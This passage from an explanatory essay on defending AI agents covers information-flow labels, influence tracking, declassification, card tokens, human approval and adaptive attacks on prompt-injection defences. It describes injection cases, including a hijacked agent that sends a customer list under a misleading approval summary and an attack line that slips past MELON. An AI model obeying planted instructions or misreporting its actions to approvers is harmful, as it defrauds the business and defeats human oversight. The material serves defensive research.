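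- The courier's web page says that a parcel was lost, so the agent refunds order 4182, taking the number from an employee's request. Nothing in the refund request came from the page, but without the page there would have been no refund.
- On Monday the agent reads an email and saves the conclusion that this customer's claims need no photograph. On Thursday, in a new session, it pays a claim without asking for one. The email is no longer in its context.

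The second case is an implicit flow, like the branch that revealed a customer's fraud flag, but with no line of code to inspect.

### Running the model again without the document

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of documents that the model needed. Suppose a user asks how many people live in New York, and a search returns a trusted page and an untrusted one that both give the population. Their method has four steps:

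1. The model answers from both pages.
2. The software removes the untrusted page and measures how likely the model is to give the same answer from the trusted page alone.
3. If the answer is still almost as likely, the model runs again with only the trusted page.
4. The system returns the new answer, labelled trusted, and discards the first one.

For a prompt x, an answer y, the full set of documents C and the reduced set C′, the test in step 2 is

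U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ,

where U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the text, and the developer chooses the tolerance λ.

The estimate in step 2 can be wrong, but the returned answer comes from a run that never contained the untrusted page, so a mistake makes the answer worse without mislabelling it. A small leak remains because the removed document still affects whether the system awards the better label, and someone who sees the label can learn something about the document.

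Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two Llama-2 models, which are now very old. They wrote 40 agent conversations, half of which included an untrusted document that the answer didn't need. The method improved the label in 85% of those 20 cases with the smaller model and 95% with the larger one. Of the improved labels, 5.6% for the smaller model and 9.5% for the larger one left out a source that the original answer had needed. The method did worse on a set of questions about news articles. With the smaller model, it found the better label in 57% of the 647 cases where one existed, and 23% of its improved labels left out a needed source.

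The method finishes before anyone uses the answer, so it can support a decision to allow or block a tool call. It requires extra runs of the model, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting material that keeps the label from improving.

In the other 20 conversations, the answer depended on the untrusted document, so its label had to stay. Most of the shop's refunds are like this. The agent pays because of what the customer wrote, so even with a perfect measure of influence, the refund request would still be labelled untrusted. Finer tracking only helps with text that didn't affect the decision, such as the courier's page that the agent opened but didn't use.

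### Auditing a finished run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches the log of a finished run for all three kinds of influence. It starts from each sensitive tool call, such as sending an email, and works back to the tools whose results an attacker might control.

NeuroTaint first checks the call for the source's content, looking for a random code that it had added to the source, then for overlapping strings, then for similar meaning. It also compares the call with separate parts of a long page, since an injection may be one paragraph among fifty. If it finds nothing, it shows a language model two versions of the history, one of which has a neutral line such as "No relevant information found" in place of the source. The model then predicts whether the agent would still have made the call, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again.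 To follow influence across sessions, NeuroTaint saves labels along with whatever the agent stores in memory.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. An attacker's content is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive call in 200 of them. The other 200 may also include both an untrusted source and a sensitive call in the same run, but the attacker's content isn't supposed to reach or influence the call. An agent using GPT-4.1 mini ran each scenario five times, and a detector counted as flagging a scenario if it flagged at least three of the runs. The table groups the results by kind of scenario, with FIDES as the comparison.

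| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: reworded or scattered text | 60 | 52 | 40 |
| Flow: a decision influenced | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: from a source marked trusted or left unlabelled | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| No flow: ordinary controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |
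| No flow: same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow: the model already knew the answer | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. It flagged all 14 controls in which the agent wrote about the same topic as the source without using it, so it is poor at distinguishing use from coincidence.

The low number of false alarms on the ordinary controls may also make NeuroTaint look more accurate than it is. Cai and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but at 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If those are the policies for scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the choice of threshold depended on knowing which runs were safe, which nobody would know beforehand in actual use.

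With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, recall fell to 54.7%. The misses may include attacks that this stronger model refused before making the sensitive call, which left no flow to detect.

### Is the comparison with FIDES fair?

The FIDES baseline flagged 108 of the 200 scenarios with a flow and 106 of the 200 without one, which is close to chance. This result is a misleading measure of FIDES, because detecting that a flow occurred is a different task from blocking a forbidden one.

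FIDES is meant to stop consequential calls that untrusted data may have influenced, even if the data did not actually influence them. If a false alarm blocks a harmless call, the user loses some work but the system stays secure.

The misses are odder, because the published FIDES labels the agent's whole context. That should catch influenced decisions within a session, yet the baseline missed 23 of 40. Cai and colleagues seem to have tested a narrower rule that raises an alarm when a known path leads from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. It may not have been connected to them properly.

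Influence that crosses sessions is a bigger problem for FIDES, because a label disappears unless someone saves it with the data. The baseline missed 25 of the 30 cross-session flows.

On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that labels unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems scored almost the same. Cai and colleagues call systems like FIDES complementary to theirs. NeuroTaint runs after the agent has acted, so it can be used to explain a fraudulent refund but not to stop one. If it had checked actions before they happened, with the same accuracy, it would have let through 13 of the 200 flows, even with no attacker trying to evade it.

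### Measuring influence inside the model

NeuroTaint analyzes only text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure influence more directly. GIF, the method of Štorek and colleagues, slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria.

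Štorek and colleagues proved that the score doesn't understate the flow, but only in the limit of very small changes. An attacker can change the whole text. Xu and colleagues point out what goes wrong when a model is confident. If it answers "approve" with a probability of 99.9%, a tiny change to the email moves almost nothing, although a different email would have produced "refuse". They show that GIF's basic influence score is at most

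2(1 − p)‖J‖²,

where p is the probability of the likeliest token and ‖J‖ measures how strongly the passage moves the model's raw scores. As p approaches 1, the signal vanishes unless ‖J‖ grows to compensate.

Sightline traces influence using attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model carries information from one position in the text to another. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output and measures how much each attention head drew on each input. Models attend to much that they don't use, so a classifier trained on labelled examples turns these measurements into a score for each input. Inputs that score below a threshold lose their labels.

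The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. The developer collects n groups of programs, draws from each group one input that did affect the output, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, that is the tenth lowest score. The chance of missing a real flow in a new program is then at most 1% on average, if the new program resembles the calibration programs.

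Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 19,672 input-output pairs, using four open models. Three large language models voted on whether each output reflected the input. The real input values weren't available, so another model had made up plausible ones. When set to miss 1% of real flows, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the needless labels, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 38% for the best competing method.

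Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, or adds about 2% to the time if it runs while the model is writing. Its result can therefore be ready before a tool call runs. If the model is closed, an open model can be run on the recorded text instead, with similar accuracy.

A smaller test used 120 steps of an AgentDojo agent under attack. With the target set at 5%, Sightline removed half of the needless labels and missed 3.9% of real flows. A policy based on the remaining labels stopped all 34 of the attack's calls. This is encouraging, but with only 34 calls, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 8%. AgentDojo's attacks are also older than Sightline and were not designed to fool it.

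The guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the calibration set, and an attacker who looks for wording that Sightline misses is deliberately producing inputs that don't. Xu and colleagues also prove that low attention to an input doesn't rule out its influence. They construct an attention head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, even though different text in the same place would reverse the output. No real flow in their data had a weight anywhere near that low. Because of the proof, though, the assurance has to come from the statistics, which describe ordinary programs.

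### Conclusions that an agent remembers

The note saying that a customer's claims need no photograph is hard to label under any scheme, because the agent itself wrote it. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that a digital signature doesn't help, since it correctly identifies the agent as the author.

MemLineage records which earlier material each new memory drew on and estimates a weight for each link. If all the links back to an outside source are above a threshold, the memory counts as untrusted and the agent can't use it to justify a sensitive action. But estimated influence fades as an agent summarises its own summaries. In a simulation where the weights shrank at each step, a threshold of 0.30 was safe for one step, but a chain of five steps needed 0.10 or less. Lowering the threshold also makes more harmless memories untrusted, which was the original problem.

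*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes a rule that needs no estimates. Each memory gets a permanent label when the agent writes it. A session becomes tainted if it reads an untrusted source or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted and can't make sensitive calls. Under this rule, Monday's email could not cause Thursday's payment, but the shop's agent also couldn't pay any refund in a session where it had opened the mailbox.

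In *PerMIT* (2026), the planning model sees only a stand-in for an untrusted memory. The system makes a trusted copy of the memory only after it displays the stored text and receives a confirmation, and the original stays untrusted. No estimate of influence can change a label, so the scheme's security depends on whoever or whatever gives the confirmation.

### Uses of an estimated label

If a tracker wrongly reports that an email influenced a refund, an employee looks at a harmless refund. If it wrongly reports no influence, the shop may pay a thief. Because the second error is much worse, the tracker's estimate is a good enough reason to add a check but a poor reason to remove one.

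Tracing influence can also help a reviewer find the relevant text. On AgentDojo, a language model that saw only the passage GIF ranked highest judged tool calls about as well as one that read the whole log, using roughly a third of the tokens. After an incident, NeuroTaint could help the shop find the email that led to a bad refund, but it couldn't establish whether the refund was owed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in general terms, noting that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

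An estimate should not be the only reason for treating a refund request as trusted. Sightline's 1% is an average over programs that weren't under attack, and the card standard wouldn't let a merchant leave out a system because of an average like that. Siddiqui and colleagues run the model again without the untrusted text, so their label doesn't depend on the estimate.

The shop could reasonably make an exception where something else already limits the damage. Because the agent's refunds are capped each day, the shop might use Sightline to decide which small refunds can skip human review. This would save its staff some time, and a missed flow could cost the shop no more than the cap allows.

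## Permitted crossings: tokens, fixed formats and human approval

A shop has to act on some of what customers write, because a boundary that blocked all untrusted text would also block honest complaints. It chooses to do this when it lets small refunds skip human review. Secrets sometimes have to cross the boundary too. For example, a customer who asks which card to check for her refund needs the last four digits of a stored card number.

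Declassification is the authorised lowering of a confidentiality label, which allows the digits to be released. The complaint can be treated as trusted after endorsement, the authorised raising of an integrity label. Neither has to change the data. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, defines a `declassify` operator that returns its input unchanged, but with a lower label. The protection comes entirely from the rules about when a program may use the operator.

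### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many definitions of a safe release by the question each one answers:

- **What** may the system release? A payroll database might give out the average salary but no individual one.
- **Who** controls the release? In Myers and Liskov's labels, for example, only the owner of a restriction may relax it.
- **Where** in the system does the release happen? Rushby's intransitive noninterference, which forces data through a chosen intermediary, is a policy of this kind.
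- **When** may it happen? A seller might release a software key only after receiving payment.

A policy about what to release can be exact. Let f(m) be the part of a secret m that the system may reveal, and let C(m) be everything an outsider sees when the secret is m. The system reveals no more than it should if, for all secrets m and n,

f(m) = f(n) implies C(m) = C(n).

If f keeps the last four digits of a card number, any two cards that share those digits must look identical from outside. If f keeps nothing, the condition is ordinary noninterference.

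A system can obey a policy on what information it may release and still leak too much, because the policy doesn't restrict who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a company reveal at most four digits of a card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for a different four each time and have all sixteen after four purchases.

### Robust declassification

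Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001 to deal with attackers who can interfere with a system. The system may release information, but an attacker must not be able to affect whether it does or what it releases. An attacker who interferes then learns no more than one who only watches.

In symbols, let C[a] be the program C running under attack a, and let s ~ t mean that two states agree on everything the attacker can read. The program is robust if, for all s ~ t and all attacks a and a′,

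C[a](s) ~ C[a](t) implies C[a′](s) ~ C[a′](t).

If one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack can either. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails the test:

```
p := u * s
```

The attacker can read `p` and change `u`, but cannot read the secret `s` directly. While `u` is zero, `p` is always zero and reveals nothing. If the attacker sets `u` to 1, they can read the secret from `p`.

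The shop's support agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it is allowed to tell a customer the last four digits of the card used for an order, and it takes the order number from her email. A stranger who writes in with someone else's order number would get the digits of that person's card. The shop could fix this by looking up the order through the customer's signed-in account.

A robust program can still release information unwisely. For example, a program that published every stored card number at midnight would be robust, because no attacker could make the leak worse. But robustness makes review easier because, as Myers and colleagues point out, the reviewer only has to check what the system releases when the attacker does nothing, instead of considering every possible attack.

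A compiler can enforce robustness by allowing declassification only where both the data and the decision to release it are trusted. An agent with a single context cannot meet this condition once it opens a stranger's email, because the email may influence every later decision. CaMeL's planning model can meet it more easily because it writes the program before the agent opens any email.

### Nonmalleable information flow

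Many useful systems have to let outsiders influence a release. In a login check, for example, the password guess comes from whoever is trying to sign in. Myers and colleagues therefore allow a program to endorse the guess first, which gives a weaker guarantee that they call qualified robustness. They define it by treating the endorsed value as though it could have been anything.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, showed that unrestricted endorsement opens another hole. In their example, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Each bid has a label that keeps it secret until both of them agree to its release. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but since the two bids are equally secret, the flow rules let his program compute with hers:

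```
bob_bid := alice_bid + 1
```

The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid as though Bob had chosen it independently, then declassifies both bids. The declassification passes the robustness test because both bids are now trusted. Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without seeing Alice's bid.

Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with transparent endorsement, a rule that a program may endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. Bob could not have read a number computed from Alice's bid, so the auctioneer must not endorse it. The corrected auction gives Alice's bid a label of her own, which is less secret than the original label but makes the auction more secure, because the flow rules stop Bob's program from copying her bid into his.

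Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning.

An agent can break the rule without malice. Suppose the refund service asks for the customer's postcode to confirm that the person writing is the customer. The agent has already looked up the order, so the postcode is in its context. If the stranger's email leaves the postcode out, the agent may helpfully fill it in. The service then treats the correct postcode as evidence that the stranger is the customer, although the stranger never knew it. Cecchetti and colleagues describe the same fault in a password checker, where the code can submit the stored password as the user's guess.

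Kanniwadi and Myers recently restated these properties in a simpler form. They compare a real attacker with an ideal attacker who lacks some power, such as Bob's power to alter data using secrets he cannot read. A program p is secure if

for every real attacker A there is an ideal attacker A′ such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧.

Each side stands for everything the program does and leaks with one of the two attackers present. If the sides always match, the real attacker gained nothing from the extra power.

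They also proved, for a small language, that if a program passes their type checker, an attacker can do no more than one who interacts with it only at declassifications and endorsements. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those lines. A company could write the software around a language model so that its few permitted crossings are just as easy to find.

### Substitutes for a card number

The card industry has its own forms of declassification. A merchant can often replace a card number with something less sensitive and share that more freely.

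**Truncation** permanently removes some of a card number's digits. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What are acceptable formats for truncation of primary account numbers?* gives a baseline of keeping at most the first six and the last four. A sixteen-digit number then has a million possible completions, or 100,000 after using the check digit to eliminate invalid ones.

According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are truncated Primary Account Numbers (PAN) required to be protected*, a system that handles only truncated numbers may be out of scope if the merchant isolates it from the cardholder data environment (CDE). The system that truncates the numbers stays in scope, along with anything connected to it. An agent that holds only a truncated number can tell a customer which card to check but cannot pay with it.

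The Council warns that two different truncations of the same card number may together reveal too much of it. An environment that contains more digits than the rules allow is in scope. Agents make such combinations more likely. If one of a company's systems keeps the beginning and end of each number and another keeps a different selection of digits, an agent that reads both combines them in its context.

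Tokens replace the full card number with another value. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the difference between 'acquiring tokens', 'issuer tokens', and 'Payment Tokens'?*, the merchant, its acquirer or a service provider creates an acquiring token after the customer presents the card. The token cannot authorise a new payment, but it works for recurring payments and for cards kept on file.

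The PCI Security Standards Council's 2011 guidelines describe systems that hold only tokens as "possibly out of scope". To qualify, a system must have no connection to the CDE or to the system that creates the tokens, and an attacker who takes it over must be unable to exchange a token for the card number. The shop's agent would stay in scope even if it held only tokens, because it reaches the payment database through the refund service. A hijacked agent could also use a token to request refunds, which a merchant can process without the card number.

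The guidelines treat tokens that can start a payment more strictly. Such a token might be in scope even if nobody can recover the card number from it, because a thief could profit from it almost as much as from the card. Scope otherwise depends on the security of card data, but for these tokens the risk of a fraudulent payment can affect it.

Payment tokens in the format set by EMVCo, a card technology body, can start payments. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* says they need a code that changes with each transaction, or other controls strong enough to prevent fraud. Visa doesn't count these tokens as account data. A merchant's system stays in scope for PCI DSS if it also handles card numbers or connects to a system that does.

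**Single-use card numbers** look like ordinary ones but work only once. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS apply to one-time or single-use PANs?* (2021) leaves that decision to the payment brands. Because the risk of fraud is low, Visa (2020) puts them out of scope unless a merchant keeps them with ordinary Visa numbers without segmentation. An agent with a single-use number can still make one wrong purchase, up to whatever limit the issuer has set.

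Newer tokens for shopping agents have narrower limits. Stripe, a payments company, offers a shared payment token with a maximum amount, an expiry date and a single seller's account where it can be used. These limits cover most of the questions that Sabelfeld and Sands ask about a release. An agent holding a $40 token for a bookshop could buy the wrong book, but it couldn't pay a thief unless the thief ran the bookshop. Another kind of token, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, works with any seller that accepts payments from agents, so it depends more on the card networks to check what the customer wanted.

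These limits protect the buyer only if an attacker cannot set them. In Stripe's design, the agent creates the token and can choose its maximum amount. If the language model filled in the seller and the amount after reading a hostile web page, the attacker would decide what to release, and the declassification would not be robust. Ordinary software should take both values from the buyer. The other parties to the payment could then check them against the shared record of consumers' instructions that EMVCo has proposed.

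### Answers in a fixed format

A program can also limit the untrusted text it accepts. In designs such as FIDES, an isolated model answers a question about an email in a fixed format, and the agent may then act on the answer. This is called endorsement, and the fixed format limits how much an attacker can steer the agent.

If there are N possible answers, the attacker's choice among them carries at most log₂ N bits.

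| Format of the answer | Possible answers | Most an attacker can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice from a list | 16 | 4 bits |
| One of the shop's orders | 10,000 | About 13 bits |
| Free text, 200 characters from a standard keyboard | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,314 bits |

The difference between 4 bits and 1,314 matters because free text can contain an instruction that nobody anticipated, while a choice from a list can only select something the designer put there. The designer can check what would happen if an attacker picked each of the sixteen options.

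The number of bits doesn't measure harm, though. The customer with the broken mug changed a single choice, between order 4182 for the mug and order 7310 for the television, and that one bit was enough to get her the price of a television. A list with fifteen harmless options and one that pays a full refund is no safer than a yes-or-no question about whether to pay.

The limit also applies to each answer separately, so it weakens as answers accumulate. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases. Two choices from a list of sixteen can specify any of 256 characters, so 200 such choices could spell out a 100-character instruction if a later program joined them and gave them to a model as text. A fixed format therefore needs a limit on how often an outsider can use it, and somebody has to check where the answers go next.

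### Human approval

When an agent proposes a refund because of a customer's email, an employee who approves it is endorsing the request. This seems the most natural kind of endorsement, since a person can judge whether a complaint is plausible, which can't be determined from a label. But it only works if people look at what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that programmers approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run certain commands. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks.

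Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

| Who or what checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
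| Anthropic's automated classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Using both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and may have paid less attention than they would at work. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that a company should not assume its own employees do well without testing them. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

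People seem to examine some approval requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections must be about taste or misunderstanding rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. A shop would probably do better to ask its employees a few questions about complete transactions than about every step.

### A summary written by the agent

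Suppose the customer with the broken mug has hijacked an agent that reads her email directly, using hidden text to request the shop's customer list. The agent drafts a reply with the list attached and requests approval. The employee sees a one-line summary that the agent wrote, "Send the customer her receipt," and approves the reply.

Sending the list is a declassification that the employee has the authority to make, but it fails the test for robustness. If the customer had sent an honest email, the same summary and the same click would have released a receipt instead of the customer list. By attacking, she controlled both what the shop released and, through the summary, whether the employee would agree. Reading the summary more carefully would not have helped, since nothing in it was suspicious.

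Software outside the agent should therefore build the approval screen from the action that is about to run. For the email, the screen should show the real recipient, the name of the attached file and the number of customers in it. For a refund, it should show the order, the item, the sum and the card that will receive the money. The employee also needs to see the customer's own message, marked as hers, to judge whether the refund is owed. The screen should show where each fact came from, because a postcode that the agent filled in could otherwise look like proof of the customer's identity. The approval must cover only the action on the screen, so if the agent changes the order number afterwards, it has to ask again.

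Even with an accurate screen, the attacker decides whether a request arrives, and she could send fifty honest-looking complaints before the malicious one. If employees tire as Anthropic's testers did, they will be about a third as likely to stop it. Strict robustness would forbid any release that her email can trigger, which would rule out most customer service. Qualified robustness is more realistic, but it relies entirely on the employee, because its guarantee doesn't cover a bad value that the employee has endorsed.

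### Three refund tools

The shop could give its agent any of three refund tools. The first takes a free-text request, which a second language model inside the refund service interprets. The second is the narrowed refund service, which takes only an order number and, in this example, pays at most $50. The third also takes only an order number but can refund the full price. An employee must approve any refund above $50 on a screen that the refund service builds.

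| | Free text | Order number, $50 cap | Order number, approval above $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hijacked agent can choose | Anything the service is able to do | Which order | Which order |
| Most it can take in one request without approval | No fixed limit | $50 | $50 |
| Effect on honest customers | None | No full refund for expensive items | A wait for expensive items |
| Components in scope | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

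The free-text tool is the most convenient and the hardest to defend. An attacker's words can pass from the email through the agent to the second model, which has direct access to the payment database. The shop cannot show that the refund service blocks an attack, so every component stays in scope.

The approval tool has a ninth component, the computer on which the employee approves refunds. This computer connects to the refund service, so the interpretation of the card rules that put the agent in scope also puts the computer in scope.

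The cap is more dependable than the approval. Suppose the television cost $900, and the shop's employees missed fraudulent refunds as often as the testers missed dangerous commands. Each attempt would cost the shop $778 on average (0.864 × $900), compared with $50 under the cap. Employees who can compare a complaint with an order may do much better than programmers glancing at commands, but the shop wouldn't know until it measured their performance. However, under the cap, a customer whose television did arrive broken would also get only $50 back from the agent.

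An attacker who knows the approval threshold can also stay below it, so the approval tool needs the daily limit as much as the capped tool does. With that limit, the approval tool is probably the best of the three for this shop. Most refunds would go through without human approval, and an employee would see only the few expensive ones, which are worth the time it takes to open and read the customer's message.

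## Testing whether a boundary holds

The shop's limits on refunds protect it only if the refund service rejects everything except an order number and the firewall blocks the other routes to the payment database. Someone has to check both, and check again whenever the shop changes something. The card industry has had routines for these checks for years, and there is some evidence about how well they work. Most testing of agents has concentrated on whether attackers can mislead the model rather than on whether limits like these hold.

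### How the card industry checks

Under Requirement 12.5.2 of the card standard, a merchant must document its scope and confirm it at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. At a minimum, PCI SSC requires the merchant to trace how card data moves through each kind of payment, including refunds, and to look for card data in unexpected places, such as backups. The merchant must also identify every system connected to the cardholder data environment (CDE), every connection from another company, and every control that separates the CDE from the rest of the network. It must justify each environment it leaves out of scope. Companies that handle card data for others must confirm their scope every six months because their networks tend to be larger and change more often.

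The assessor then validates the scope separately, and the merchant cannot treat this as a substitute for its own confirmation.

Requirement 11.4.5 adds a penetration test, in which someone attacks the segmentation to see whether it holds. A merchant that relies on segmentation needs this test every 12 months and after any change to the segmentation controls. Requirement 11.4.6 shortens the interval to six months for service providers. The tester has to cover every control in use and confirm that the CDE is isolated from all out-of-scope systems. An organisationally independent employee may do the work. One suggested technique is port scanning, in which software tries each numbered channel on a machine to see which ones respond.

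PCI SSC says in its guidance on internal penetration tests that finding nothing is "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". That is sensible advice for an open-ended search for flaws, but a segmentation test checks only whether traffic from one network can reach another. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence in a segmentation test, although the tester may still miss an unusual route.

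A clean test result can also go out of date even if the network doesn't change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models solved it with their cyber safeguards turned off. Attackers with similar models may find a route that last year's tester missed.

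### How long compliance lasts

The telecommunications company Verizon also employs card-standard assessors. For years it published the share of organisations that were fully compliant at an interim check between annual assessments. The share was 20% in its 2015 report, according to Digital Transactions, and Verizon put it at 55.4% for 2016. It had fallen to 27.9% by the 2020 report, according to Verizon's announcement, *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*. In assessments conducted in 2020, 75 of 173 organisations (43.3%) passed, according to Verizon's *Methodology*.

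These figures don't show a reliable trend, because the organisations differ from year to year. For instance, the share from Asia and the Pacific rose significantly in 2020. The 2015 report's sample consisted of large multinational firms, which may not resemble a small online shop. Violino (2015) also cites that report's finding that only 29% of organisations were still fully compliant less than a year after an assessor validated them.

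"Fully compliant" is a demanding standard, though. The 173 reports from 2020 covered 77,504 controls, or 448 each, and an organisation had to have all 448 in place to pass. If controls lapsed independently, a pass rate of 43.3% would mean that each was in place about 99.8% of the time. They probably don't, since a company that neglects one control is likely to neglect others. The pass rate alone doesn't show how many of the failures opened a route to card data.

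Verizon also reported in 2017 that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. This is unlikely to be due to chance. If 44.6% of organisations were non-compliant and compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, the probability that ten breached organisations were all non-compliant would be about 0.03%.

This is still a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Investigators examine a breached company knowing that something failed, so they may well find lapses that a routine assessment would miss. Target, for example, had passed an assessment about two months before its attackers got in. Companies that stay compliant probably also take precautions that the standard doesn't require. Verizon also sells assessments, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. To show that compliance itself prevents breaches, researchers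 would have to compare otherwise similar companies that did and did not keep the controls in place.

### Testing the testers

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, ran a more direct experiment on one part of the system, the commercial services that scan merchants' websites from outside and certify those that pass. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and ordered scans from six services. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the card rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before receiving a certificate. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

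| Scanning service | Approved by the Council? | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share their technology | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Even the best left seven, all of which the rules required the shop to fix. None noticed that the shop sent login details unencrypted or that its login forms were vulnerable to SQL injection. Some services certified the shop even after finding that its database accepted connections from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure.

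Rahaman and colleagues ran a lighter scan, with 17 checks, on 1,203 real e-commerce sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification.

The experiment is several years old, and it tested outside scans, not on-site audits or segmentation tests, which may be more rigorous. But under the usual thresholds, only merchants with more than six million transactions a year always need an on-site audit, so many online shops rely on a scan and a self-assessment questionnaire. The experiment also didn't measure whether shops with more flaws had more breaches.

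### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Researchers have often tested defences against prompt injection by collecting attacks that worked before, running them against the defended model and counting the successes. This method has the same weakness as a poor scan. A defence can do well because its designers prepared for those attacks, while a real attacker would look for one they hadn't prepared for.

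*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted. In the search attack, software tries a piece of text on the defended system, scores how close it came to working, and has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. Another attack trains the attacking model on its own successes. More than 500 people also tried to break defences by hand in a red-teaming competition.

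The table gives the results for the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
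| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed, and MetaSecAlign had let 2% succeed. The other two of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 98% of the time.

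The attack on MELON was adapted to how that defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it to summarise what the tools returned instead of giving it the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text, so MELON flags it. The attackers added a line telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising. The malicious call then appeared only in the first run, so MELON did not flag it.

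Filters failed for the simpler reason that an attack can look like a legitimate instruction to a reader who doesn't know the company's policies. One successful text said that a new company policy required anyone who moved a calendar appointment to log the change by deleting a certain file.

These rates come from conditions that favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed a lot of computing power, and the search attack received the filters' confidence scores after each attempt, whereas someone who emails the shop sees only the reply. But that person could build a similar agent with the same model and practise on it in private. People may also be more dangerous than the software. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded in all of them, while the search attack succeeded in 69%.

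All 12 defences depend on a model behaving well or on a detector recognising an attack. They don't include designs like CaMeL or FIDES, which restrict what the agent can do with untrusted data, so the results don't show that those designs fail.

### Current models and repeated attempts

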